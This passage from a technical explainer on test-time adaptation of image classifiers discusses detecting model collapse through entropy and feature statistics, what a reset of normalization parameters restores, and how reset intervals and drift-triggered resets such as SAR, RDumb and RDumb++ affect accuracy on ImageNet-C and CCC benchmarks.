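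Average entropy is also hard to use as a warning of collapse, because successful adaptation lowers it too. SAR keeps a moving average of entropy and resets the model when it falls below 0.2 (the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.9). A higher threshold could trigger needless resets, while a very low one detects collapse only after it has happened. The gradient's length can rise suddenly before entropy falls that far, but Niu and colleagues (2023) found that its normal range differs between models and corruptions, so each deployment would need its own threshold.

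*Adapt in the Wild* looks for earlier signs in the features. It passes a central feature vector to the classifier head and measures the entropy of the resulting prediction. A confident, low-entropy prediction means the features as a whole lean towards one class. Under severe shift, the growth of this bias accelerated early in adaptation. Correlations between feature dimensions fell or stayed stable while adaptation improved accuracy, but rose sharply once collapse occurred.

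### What a reset restores

Resetting γ and β to their source values removes all accumulated drift. With batch normalization, the model still standardizes with batch statistics after a reset, so it behaves like the statistics-only baseline, not the original model. The program should also clear the optimizer's momentum, which would otherwise push the first new updates in the old direction.

The reset also discards everything useful the model has learned about the current conditions. In the EATA experiments on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Tent's average error was 57.4% when its updates accumulated over each corruption and 69.4% when it was reset after every batch. Using new normalization statistics without updating γ and β gave 66.5%. The benefit of learning γ and β thus came from accumulating updates, which also makes drift possible.

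Resetting less often can keep most of this benefit. Press and colleagues tried different intervals for RDumb on four corruptions outside the standard 15. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. ETA needed only about 200 steps to reach its highest accuracy on a new corruption, after which accuracy declined more slowly than it had risen. Press and colleagues used labels to choose the interval. A less stable loss, such as Tent's, might need a shorter interval.

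*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects to scheduled resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and no single interval is likely to suit every stream. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the model when a score based on entropy or on the divergence between predictions indicates drift. On medium CCC streams of one million images, this improved accuracy by two to three points over RDumb.

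Even a well-timed reset does not correct the entropy loss that caused the drift. When Niu and colleagues (2023) added SAR's automatic reset to Tent on the group-normalized ResNet-50, with images sorted by class, average accuracy rose from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the unadapted model's 30.6%.
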